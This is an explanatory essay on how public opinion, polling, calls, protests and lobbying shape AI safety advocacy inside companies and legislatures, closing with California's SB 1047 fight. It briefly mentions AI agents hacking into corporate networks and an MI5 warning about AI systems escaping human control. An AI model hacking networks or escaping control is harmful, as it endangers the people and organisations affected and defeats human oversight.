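# Public pressure and internal safety advocacy in AI companies and legislatures

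## How public demand reaches people inside companies and legislatures

Internal safety advocates, or insiders, are people with a role in a decision who try to make their own institution adopt, keep or enforce a safety measure. In artificial intelligence, they work mainly in the companies that build AI systems, especially frontier developers (which train the most capable general-purpose models), and in the legislatures that could regulate those companies. Insiders usually can't win on their own. Most Americans tell pollsters they want tighter control of AI, and in 2026 many petitioned and voted on closely related issues. This section is about how that outside demand affects insiders and the executives and politicians who resist them.

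The drafter of a bill, whether the legislator who sponsors it or the aide who writes its text, decides what it would require and which amendments to accept in return for votes. The drafter could, for instance, require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, but has no final say over whether a committee takes up the bill, how colleagues vote, or whether a governor or president signs it. Even after a state bill becomes law, Congress can override it by passing a federal rule on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an assessment of a federal bill known as GAAIA, says that AI safety advocates would not decide whether the bill passed. House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a win before the midterm elections, and House Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

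A safety researcher at an AI developer designs tests, interprets the results and can recommend that the company delay a release or restrict a product, but executives set the release date, the testing budget and the limits on what outsiders may learn. Much of the argument inside a company is about safety commitments, which are stated promises, voluntary or legally required, about testing, disclosure, permitted uses or pausing. A researcher who thinks the company is breaking a commitment can object and, if that fails, leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose views appear in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, quit OpenAI in 2024 because he believed it was not behaving responsibly. Researchers who leave can speak in public more easily, but they lose whatever say they had in the company's decisions.

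### From opinion to demand

Executives and legislators can respond only to opinion that reaches them. Visible public demand reaches them through calls, letters, protests, boycotts, press coverage, votes, and polls that someone shows them. Other opinion is latent, meaning that people hold a view and would share it with a pollster, but nobody in power has to take it into account. Opinion also has a direction (which side people take) and a salience (how much weight they give the issue against everything else they care about), and on AI the two diverge about as far as they can.

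Polls in 2026 found that most Americans wanted more regulation of AI. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In May, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% very urgent. Given a choice of priorities for regulation, 80% picked protecting the public interest and 19% promoting innovation. By October, 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast" and only 8% "too slow", according to an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*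 (2026). About 8 in 10 wanted the government to treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important.

All of those questions mentioned AI, and very few people bring it up unprompted. In July, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Fewer than 0.5% gave an answer that Gallup classed as "Advancement of computers/technology", compared with 28% for government and poor leadership, 12% for immigration and 11% for the cost of living. Gallup might have counted fears of losing a job to AI under unemployment instead, but that category drew only 1%.

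Slightly more voters choose AI when pollsters offer a list of issues. When the news outlet Puck (2026) had voters choose from 16 issues in July, 2% put AI first and 4% put it first or second, compared with 29% and 45% for the cost of living. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive House districts picked AI as the issue that "Congress should make a top priority". AI ranks much higher when people are asked about their fears, though they can fear many things and still vote on the cost of living. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (in Greek) reports that Chapman University's annual survey placed AI's harm to the political process third among Americans' fears, at 51.9%, and its harm to the economy seventh.

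In an autumn Quinnipiac University poll, nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to back a candidate who supports stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). The university's analyst described the choice as one between a candidate for guardrails and a candidate who is more "go, go, go". This result should be read with caution, because voters also weigh candidates' positions on other issues, such as abortion and petrol prices. After the November midterms, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found AI at the bottom of its list of what drove votes, with 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*), although exit polls that asked about AI and data centers by name gave them far more weight. When Cygnal asked the same respondents which industries Democrats should crack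 down on, they placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers.

Data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, are the one issue on which public feeling was both strong and visible. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported for Gallup that seven in ten Americans opposed having one built locally, with 48% of all adults strongly opposed. In November the side against development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, by the count Mills uses. Lundry (2026), a pollster who built a tracker of these contests, counts 46 of 47 in *Data Center Doldrums* and denies that this was an election about AI at all. He thinks voters were angry about household bills, and data centers were the part of the problem they could see. The wording also mattered. The restrictive side averaged 76% where the ballot text contained the words "data center"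 and 64% where it did not.

Open-ended survey answers partly support him. In the August survey behind Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28% of respondents raised environmental harm, 15% quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A drafter who wants model testing can truthfully tell colleagues that voters are angry, but colleagues can reply that most of that anger is about other issues.

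### What demand gives an insider

Most simply, public demand gives insiders information to use. Legislators do not necessarily know what their districts think, and an insider who can show them may change their estimate of how constituents will react to a vote. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (AI Policy Institute, February 2026) presented polling from ten named House districts, including Iowa's third and New York's seventeenth, and from 3,969 likely voters across eight states. An aide to one of those ten members could cite results from the member's own district instead of a national average. The institute campaigns for regulation, so a sceptical member will want to see the poll questions. Experiments have tested whether this kind of information influences real legislators. Inside a company, the useful information is about how the public sees the company. A researcher could show executives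 a CBS News (2026) poll in which 78% of adults said AI companies are trying to encourage AI's use to "give themselves more power", though 71% also credited them with pursuing scientific and medical advances.

Visible public demand gives insiders political cover because they can point to it when someone accuses them of acting alone or against the institution's interest. This works even when everyone already knows the facts. A researcher who says "I think we should wait" is offering a personal judgement and may look timid. If the same researcher says that customers and reporters will ask why the company did not wait, the objection is about the company's interests. Politicians also need cover against their own side. President Trump strongly backed data center construction, yet many Republican candidates had moved away from unrestricted building by Election Day, according to Talking Points Memo.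 Local opposition gave them a reason they could state publicly for breaking with him.

Outside allies can do what an insider's job forbids. Advocacy groups can publish and lobby, journalists can ask for documents, and third-party evaluators, outside organisations such as METR that developers give access for testing, can confirm or contradict a company's claims. Allies on both sides also bring money, often through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future, a network whose backers include OpenAI's president, favours lighter regulation, while a rival network, Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, supports tighter rules. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) judges that the industry's spending made AI a more visible issue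 for voters, a side effect its donors presumably did not want.

Public demand can also mean that a company or politician who visibly resists a safety measure loses more customers, staff, investors, votes or standing. An executive may therefore adopt a measure they think is pointless. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of campaign finance records shortly before the vote, reports a possible sign of this pressure. The two AI networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular they were, but this is an inference. Donors might prefer safe seats in any year, because the money also buys goodwill from people who are nearly certain to be in office.

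### What demand can cost an insider

Suppose a researcher argues for a delay on Monday and a newspaper publishes the same argument on Friday. Colleagues will wonder whether the researcher was involved, even if there was no connection. Managers who suspect disloyalty can leave the researcher out of meetings, and most of the researcher's influence came from that access. A legislative aide runs a similar risk when a group the aide is known to be friendly with floods the office with calls.

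Executives may also respond to pressure with secrecy. If they expect a frank memo about a dangerous test result to reach the press, they have a reason to show the result to fewer people, or to prefer that nobody write the memo. The next researcher to raise a concern then has less evidence, and outsiders have less to check, even though the company can look more careful in public.

In legislatures, the danger is polarisation. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) describes how congressional Democrats responded to the Trump administration's use of AI in government by calling for a halt to part of it, while still supporting AI that complied with existing law. The essay cites this as an example of one party's actions dictating the other's position. Once a measure is associated with one party, an insider in the other can no longer use public demand to justify supporting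 it, because that demand seems to come from opponents. Polling in late 2026 showed some partisan division, with about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans telling AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. But in the Reuters/Ipsos poll that CNA covers, 61% of Republicans still supported stricter regulation, compared with 80% of Democrats, and few of AP-NORC's respondents thought either party had the advantage on AI.

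### A worked example

In an invented example, a safety measure would cost a company 10. Refusing it carries a 20% chance of a scandal that would cost 30, for an expected cost of 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the company refuses. A visible campaign then raises the chance of a scandal to 50%, because more people are watching, and the expected cost of refusing rises to 15. Adopting the measure is now cheaper than refusing it. Economists and political scientists would call the company's decision to adopt it a concession, a change in conduct or law that the target of a campaign would not otherwise have made.

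But the company can also make a token promise that costs 2 and calms critics enough to bring the chance back to 20%. The total is then 2 + 6 = 8, which is less than the total for either refusing or conceding. This is a symbolic response, because it eases criticism without changing the company's conduct. If outsiders can check the promise, find it empty and stay angry, the chance remains at 50% and the total is 2 + 15 = 17.

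| The company's choice | No campaign | Campaign, promise calms critics | Campaign, promise calms nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Make a token promise | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| Adopt the measure | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The tests cost 10 and a scandal costs 30, so adopting the tests becomes cheaper than refusing them once the chance of a scandal passes one in three. A campaign that raises the chance from 20% to 30% therefore brings the company close to adopting them, but the public sees no change. An insider can also help by lowering the cost of the tests. If a researcher finds a way to run the same tests for 5, adopting them is cheaper even without a campaign, because a 20% chance of a scandal has an expected cost of 6.

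The example assumes that adopting the measure entirely removes the risk of a scandal. If a chance *r* remains, adopting costs 10 + 30*r*, which under the campaign is less than the cost of refusing only if *r* is below one in six. The example also assumes that executives know the odds. In practice they guess, and much of an insider's work is arguing about that guess.

In practice, it can be hard to tell how firmly a safety promise binds a company. CNA reports that in the autumn of 2026, six leading AI developers agreed with President Trump on voluntary safety principles that included work with "independent auditors". Auditors could make it harder for companies to break their promises unnoticed. But the agreement states no consequences for a company that does not comply, so its value depends on what the auditors get to see and whether they may tell anyone.

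### Telling cause from coincidence

The same accident can prompt both a protest against a company and a new safety measure inside it, so it is often wrong to credit the protest for the measure. CNA lists AI agents hacking into corporate networks among the reasons for public interest in AI, and an incident like that would alarm a company's own security staff even if the public never heard of it.

Campaigners also have limited time and choose targets where they think they can win, so their record will overstate how well pressure works in general. The ballot results have this problem. Residents of Wilmington, Ohio, gathered signatures to challenge their council's rezoning of about 546 acres for data centers, and in November overturned it by about 80%. Places where nobody cared enough to collect signatures held no such vote, so they are not counted in the 46 of 47 figure.

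The reasons people give for changing position may understate or overstate the role of public pressure. An executive who gave in to it might cite conscience instead, while a politician might say he listened to the people when he had planned the change for months. Outsiders then have to infer the real reason. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns whom Mills quotes, thought growing public resistance explained why Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania became sceptical about data centers as the election approached, but he admitted that he had not seen the governors' internal polling.

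Five checks can strengthen the inference that public demand caused a change. The demand must have come before the decision to make the change. The target's earlier statements should show that it was not already moving toward it. An analyst should also consider other possible causes from the same period, such as a lawsuit, a new owner or an election. Comparable targets that faced less pressure should have changed less. The change should last after public attention fades, since a promise that lapses within months was probably symbolic. Passing these checks does not prove causation, and a case may pass only some of them.

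Lundry notes that the developer's deal in Wilmington reportedly fell apart over the summer, months before the vote. The vote therefore cannot have ended the deal. The cause might have been the petition, the prospect of losing the vote, or a problem with the project unrelated to the residents.

Shapiro's case is better evidence of public pressure. He had supported data center projects, and in July a Quinnipiac poll found that 56% of voters approved of him overall but only 24% approved of his handling of data centers. In August he announced what he called the "strictest guardrails in the nation", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The announcement came after the poll and went against his earlier position, as expected if public pressure caused it. Comparing him with other politicians is less helpful, because politicians of both parties around the country were reversing themselves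 in the same months. Public pressure could explain that, but so could anything else they had in common, such as rising power bills. His Republican opponent was also running advertisements about his past support, and it is hard to say whether they were a separate cause or the way the public's anger reached him. He won another term in November, and what happens to the guardrails now that the campaign is over will be better evidence than anything he said during it.

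## Experiments on what legislators and their staff do when the public speaks

Nobody can test whether Shapiro would have changed his position without the poll, but researchers can test the effect of hearing from the public across many legislators by choosing at random which ones do. The two groups should then be alike on average in every other respect, so a difference in how they vote is probably due to what they heard. Political scientists have run only a few experiments like this on serving politicians. The main ones concern state spending, school bullying and asylum, so applying their results to AI requires extrapolation.

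### Telling legislators what their districts think

In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature held a special session on the governor's spending proposals. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote*, surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results from their own districts. Those legislators were "much more likely to vote in line with constituent opinion" than legislators who weren't sent results.

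A simple count of yes votes could have missed this effect, because legislators who learn that their district likes a proposal may move towards it while those with hostile districts move away, and the changes cancel out. An insider who shows members a poll therefore helps a bill only in districts that favour it. Most districts probably favour AI regulation in general, given the national majorities, but a particular clause on testing or liability could poll quite differently.

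The experiment was small. New Mexico has 112 legislators, so at most 56 received results, and a few changed votes would shift the estimate considerably. The survey results were also imprecise. Even if respondents were divided evenly among the 70 districts of the lower house, each district's result would come from about 150 people and have a margin of error of about eight points.

It is unclear whether legislators pass such information on to one another. If they do, briefing a few members of a committee might be enough. Alexander Coppock reanalysed the New Mexico data in 2014 and concluded that the results had spread among like-minded legislators, making the total effect nearly twice the original estimate. He withdrew that conclusion in *Information Spillovers* (2016) because his code had wrongly treated all legislators as equally close ideologically. Once he fixed the error, there was too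 little evidence that hearing the results second-hand changed anyone's vote. Until someone shows otherwise, an insider should assume that each member needs to see the numbers directly.

### Emails and phone calls

Daniel Bergan, a political scientist at Michigan State University, tested the effect of emails in *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, published in 2009. Volunteers emailed randomly chosen New Hampshire legislators in support of an upcoming bill and did not email the rest. The emails raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points, according to *Writing your representatives*, a review of this evidence on the Effective Altruism Forum. Legislators received only about three emails each, but each represents only about 3,000 people, according to the same review. The result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. But small experiments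 tend to reach significance only when their estimates come out high, so the true effect may well be below 20 points.

Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, ran a similar experiment in Michigan in 2011, using phone calls about a bill that would require every school district to adopt a policy against bullying. A consulting firm called constituents, told them about the bill and about a teenager who had killed himself after being assaulted, and offered to connect them immediately to their legislator to ask for a yes vote. The researchers randomly assigned legislators to receive 22, 33, 65 or no calls, though the actual numbers differed slightly. Being assigned any calls raised a legislator's probability of voting for the bill by about 12 percentage points.

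That figure is imprecise because Michigan has only 148 legislators. If half had received calls and half had not, and 86% of the first group and 74% of the second had voted yes, the standard formula would give a 95% range for the difference of about zero to 25 points. Bergan and Cole's estimate is more precise than this because they sorted legislators by party, chamber, past votes and the politics of their districts before randomising, which made the groups more alike.

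In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, Bergan (2015) reports that 65 calls had no more effect than 22. He suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely on most issues that even a few calls are enough. The forum review is more cautious because the experiment was too small to detect differences between the three groups. The same caution applies to Bergan's finding that party, gender and the closeness of the last election made no detectable difference.

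Only supporters of the bill got through to their legislators, and Bergan and Cole acknowledge that callers are not a representative sample of constituents. Their result is therefore evidence that legislators respond to contact, not that they respond to majority opinion, and a campaign for a no vote might have worked just as well. The bill also faced little rival campaigning, although at least one conservative Christian group opposed it. An AI bill that a well-funded industry is fighting would face much more rival campaigning.

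Constituents may still have an advantage over professional lobbyists. *Writing your representatives* cites four field experiments, published by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer in 2024, in which lobbyists' outreach had no significant effect on legislators' positions. Those experiments involved only three lobbyists and one or two meetings with each legislator. Lobbyists say their influence comes from knowing legislators for years, which an experiment lasting a few weeks cannot reproduce.

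### Protests

In the spring of 2015, Wouters and Walgrave (*Demonstrating Power*, 2017) showed fictional television reports of a protest to 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 ministers and six party leaders. About 65% of the politicians they contacted took part. In every report, marchers in Brussels asked for a clearer and more humane asylum procedure, but the researchers varied four other features of the protest. The march drew either about 500 people or more than 5,000, and either all of them made the same demand or some called for peace in Syria instead. It either stayed calm or ended in broken shop windows and arrests, and the marchers either had another protest planned or did not.

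Each politician watched two opposite versions, in random order, and rated from 0 to 10 how much the issue mattered, how far they agreed with the marchers and how likely they were to act. The table shows how many points each feature added, with the standard error in brackets. An effect of at least twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Feature of the protest | Importance | Agreement | Intended action |
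|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.35 (0.10) | 0.28 (0.11) | 0.44 (0.11) |
| United | 0.28 (0.10) | 0.35 (0.11) | 0.35 (0.11) |
| Peaceful | 0.03 (0.10) | 0.38 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.11) |
| Committed | 0.18 (0.10) | 0.11 (0.11) | 0.16 (0.11) |

Size and unity raised all three ratings. Peaceful behaviour raised agreement but did not clearly make politicians more willing to act, and the effects of commitment could be due to chance. All four features together raised average agreement from 5.3 to 6.4. Politicians' existing beliefs mattered far more. The researchers' model predicts an agreement rating of 8.59 from the most sympathetic type of politician and 2.39 from the least sympathetic. Politicians on the left and right seemed to respond to the features in much the same way, though the sample may have been too small to detect moderate differences.

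The result on unity matters for AI because the public's complaints include power bills, jobs and loss of human control. No Belgian politician opposes peace in Syria, so Wouters and Walgrave conclude that the mixed message itself weakened the protest. A march against both data centers and untested models might draw a larger crowd but lose some of the benefit of its size because legislators can't tell what the marchers want.

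Every politician in the experiment saw a protest, so the results compare different protests and can't show what a protest achieves compared with none. The politicians also answered minutes after watching, with no colleagues or party leaders to object, and a promise to ask a question in parliament is fairly easy to make to a researcher.

In *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests*, Leuschner (2024) gave 1,003 local politicians written scenarios that varied how peaceful and large a protest was and how easily politicians could act on its demand. Politicians were most responsive to peaceful protests. She argues that politicians respond to protests they expect their own voters to support. If so, a protest matters to them mainly for what it suggests about people who did not attend.

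### What legislators believe without these signals

Politicians can learn from these signals because they often misjudge what their constituents want. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, published in 2018, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron reported surveys from 2012 and 2014 in which 3,765 state politicians estimated their constituents' opinions on nine issues. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans made the larger errors.

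Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians hear from an unrepresentative group. Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators in those years, particularly Republican legislators. If so, contact from constituents, which changed votes in Michigan, also misleads legislators when one side does more of it. Their study gives no reason to assume a particular error on AI, which divides the parties less than most of the nine issues they studied did. A legislator might overestimate support for testing rules after a week of calls from campaigners, or underestimate it after a month of meetings with developers.

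Legislators rely on aides, who decide which letters and meetings deserve attention. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed 101 senior congressional aides for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019). The aides misjudged opinion in their districts and states, and their own views influenced their estimates. Those who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more distorted perceptions. This is a correlation, and aides who already lean towards business may choose to meet more business groups. The sample is also small, and aides who answer academics' surveys may differ from those who don't. Still, the finding is consistent with the idea that aides who hear mostly from companies come to believe that companies' views represent the district's.

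A summary from the Scholars Strategy Network describes a field experiment by Joshua Kalla and Broockman in which congressional offices were more willing to hear from people presented as donors than from people presented as ordinary constituents. None of them was a famous donor, and Kalla and Broockman infer that large donors must get access even more easily. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

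Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) explains why this matters most when few people are paying attention. He compared political fights over corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, and found that managers usually got the rules they wanted while voters ignored the subject. The issues were technical, so legislators deferred to the people who ran companies. Business groups kept specialists on the subject year after year, supplied members for the working groups that wrote the rules, and gave reporters their account of what was at stake. Politicians had little reason to learn enough to oppose them, because doing so would win few votes.

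Business loses much of this advantage when voters start to care about an issue. Politicians can then gain votes by opposing companies, rivals can attack politicians who defer to business, and private access to a minister is worth less because the minister has to explain the decision in public. Culpepper's theory fits the contrast between data centers, on which officials changed position after residents mobilised, and model testing, which few voters name as a priority. Companies can still spend money, threaten to leave or persuade voters, so the theory doesn't imply that the public side always wins even then.

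Culpepper's account is in some tension with the experiments on contacts. Bergan expects calls to have less effect on publicised and polarising issues, because legislators already have firm positions and hear from many people. So 22 calls might change a vote on an obscure bill, but an industry lobbyist can also rewrite a clause of that bill unnoticed. Publicity makes the rewriting riskier but reduces the effect of each call.

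### Briefing UK lawmakers about AI

ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has tried to inform legislators directly. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes the meetings she held as a policy adviser there between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the lawmakers she met were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She also held eight meetings with staff alone. Her sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers about twice as many lawmakers.

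ControlAI later reported that it had briefed over 150 parliamentarians and that over 100 lawmakers supported its campaign on extinction risk. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 lawmakers supported the demand that government formally treat superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Dividing supporters by briefings would not give a success rate, because a lawmaker can sign without a briefing.

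All of this is a campaign's account of its own work, with no control group. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI risk are likely to be more interested in it than those who ignore the invitation. At least one supporter, Viscount Camrose, is a former minister for AI and already knew the subject. Other events were also drawing attention to it. In January 2026, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, opened a debate prompted by a warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems that escape human control. He thanked ControlAI for help with his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). ControlAI clearly influenced what he said, but he might have spoken on the subject anyway.

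ControlAI could get better evidence with little extra effort. It can't meet everyone at once, so it could list the lawmakers it wants to brief, put them in random order, and compare the first half with the second before briefing the second half.

The effect of constituents' emails is even harder to isolate. *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach*, a forum post assessing the campaign, reports that ControlAI's roughly 50,000 UK subscribers sent over 10,000 emails. A lawmaker who then signed may have read those emails, attended a briefing, or both. Without knowing how many emails each lawmaker received, nobody can tell whether the emails made the briefings more persuasive.

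A campaign about extinction may also win support in polls but make people less likely to write to legislators. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Porter Magee 2020), by the head of an education advocacy group, describes a climate experiment by Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline involving about 101,000 people. Warnings that climate change threatened recipients' food or health moved opinion towards environmental action but cut petition signatures by 15% and 13%. Fear seems to have made people less willing to give their time. A more personal approach had better results in a health care campaign, where quoting members' earlier words back to them raised the share who signed a pledge from 3.7% to 11.0%.

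### From state votes to AI bills

Congressional offices receive far more messages than legislators in New Hampshire and Michigan. Based on figures in *Writing your representatives*, a congressional office typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, so 22 calls would have been about 2% of a week's contacts. New Hampshire's three emails amount to one for every thousand residents. Matching that ratio in a US House district of about 760,000 people would take about 760 emails.

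The review uses a model to extend the two experiments to Congress, scaling by population and then doubling the effort required because Congress gets more attention. In the model, 19,000 messages would give a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a federal vote. The review estimates that passing a federal AI safety law would cost around $58 million, compared with $3.1 million for a California bill, but warns that nobody could buy a law this way. The figures rest on two bills in two states and a good deal of guesswork, so they are useful mainly for showing how much less the same effort might achieve in Congress.

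Many messages are also copies of one another. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* reports a survey of state legislators in which more messages made no difference to responsiveness on prominent issues and reduced it on obscure ones. One more email costs a campaign almost nothing, so legislators learn little from the number of emails about how much people care, and trust in the sender matters more. This seems to contradict the New Hampshire result, but that study involved only three emails to legislators who receive few, and what legislators say in a survey can differ from how they vote. Congressional staff say that personal messages work better. In a survey cited in Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence*, 88% of staff said such emails influence the lawmakers they work for, though they may feel obliged to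 say so.

Changing votes also affects whether a bill passes only when the count is close. If 12 members of a 100-seat chamber switch to yes, that is enough to pass a bill that had 40 supporters but not one that had 30. In a legislature where party leaders decide what reaches the floor, a bill may never get a vote.

The largest gap between these studies and an AI drafter's work is that the studies measured votes on bills already written, or intentions to act. A drafter may spend months defending a few words, such as whether a developer must test a model before release or only describe how it would test one. A legislator can vote yes on either version and tell callers that they got what they asked for. ControlAI instead wrote a whole bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. ControlAI chose the wording but had almost no control over whether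 anyone voted on the bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

Michigan's anti-bullying bill illustrates how public attention might affect a bill's wording. Earlier in 2011, the state senate had passed a version that exempted certain behaviour from its definition of bullying, and the press criticised the exemption. Bergan and Cole think this coverage may have pushed senators to support the later bill. The callers in their experiment, by contrast, didn't read or ask for particular clauses, but urged their legislators to support "the current anti-bullying bill".

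## California's vetoed bill of 2024 and the law of 2025

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills to regulate the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. The bills were very different, and so were the fights over them. A surge of public worry probably doesn't explain the different outcomes, because the Pew Research Center found about half of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and 2025.

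### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million, which only a handful of companies could afford. The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training began, explaining how it would test the model and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish it with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

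From 2026, an outside auditor would check each developer's compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also sue for damages.

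Companies had already promised to do some of this. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece attacking the veto, points out that OpenAI, Google and Meta had told the White House and other governments they would test their models for dangerous abilities. Wiener wanted the promises to be binding because "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

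### What Wiener changed, and at whose request

The first important change strengthened the bill, and people inside AI companies helped bring it about. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks from AI were not yet illegal. The Assembly's privacy committee soon recommended broader protections, and its staff's analysis opens by quoting the letter. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told The Markup that she had helped add the protections because industry insiders felt muzzled by non-disclosure agreements.

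There is rarely such good documentary evidence that a letter influenced a bill. But Vox had also just reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements or forfeit valuable shares, and that report alone might have persuaded the committee. The companies also put up little resistance. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters about the bill but wrote little about whistleblowers.

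Wiener made his largest cuts to the bill on 15 August, three weeks after Anthropic had asked for many of them. In its letter, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all its proposed changes. Under its proposal, companies would choose their own precautions. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against a company that failed to publish or follow its safety protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability.

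The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was one of three advocacy groups that co-sponsored the bill. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the fund, lists changes that match many of Anthropic's requests. Wiener dropped a planned state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or imminent danger, and removed the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state. He also replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* says this probably made the bill less rigorous but easier to interpret, because courts have applied the "reasonable care" standard for hundreds of years.

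Wiener refused some of Anthropic's other requests. The company wanted to extend the deadline for reporting an incident from 72 hours to 15 days, narrow the whistleblower protections and remove identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power. The bill kept the 72-hour deadline, the identity checks and most of the whistleblower protections.

On 21 August, after Wiener had agreed to amendments that gave up much of the bill's enforcement, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. The same day, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier models and that California's engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*,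 2024). That was a slight exaggeration, since OpenAI had objected to state agencies enforcing rules about national security, but it had said almost nothing about the amendments.

Several members of Congress were also dissatisfied. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had added "flexibility and clarity" but said there were "still substantial problems" with the bill's basic design. Removing particular clauses can't win over opponents who object to a state regulating frontier models at all.

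The public had little influence over these amendments. A poll can show that people want safety tests, but very few respondents could say whether they prefer "reasonable assurance" or "reasonable care". The advocacy groups understood the difference, but they could not credibly threaten to abandon the only bill of its kind. Anthropic could offer or withhold its approval, so Wiener had more reason to bargain with it.

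### The two coalitions

The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May. After the summer's lobbying and the amendments, the Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the copy of Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The Senate had enough votes, but the Assembly was six short of the required 54.

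Besides OpenAI, the opponents included Meta, Google, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing free, modifiable models if they might be held responsible for what others did with them. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter circulated by Y Combinator that claimed developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The version they were criticising made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's testing, which is different from failing to anticipate misuse.

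The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the congressional Democrats Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren had urged Newsom to veto the bill. Their opposition gave him political cover, because he could say that leading members of his own party had asked for the veto.

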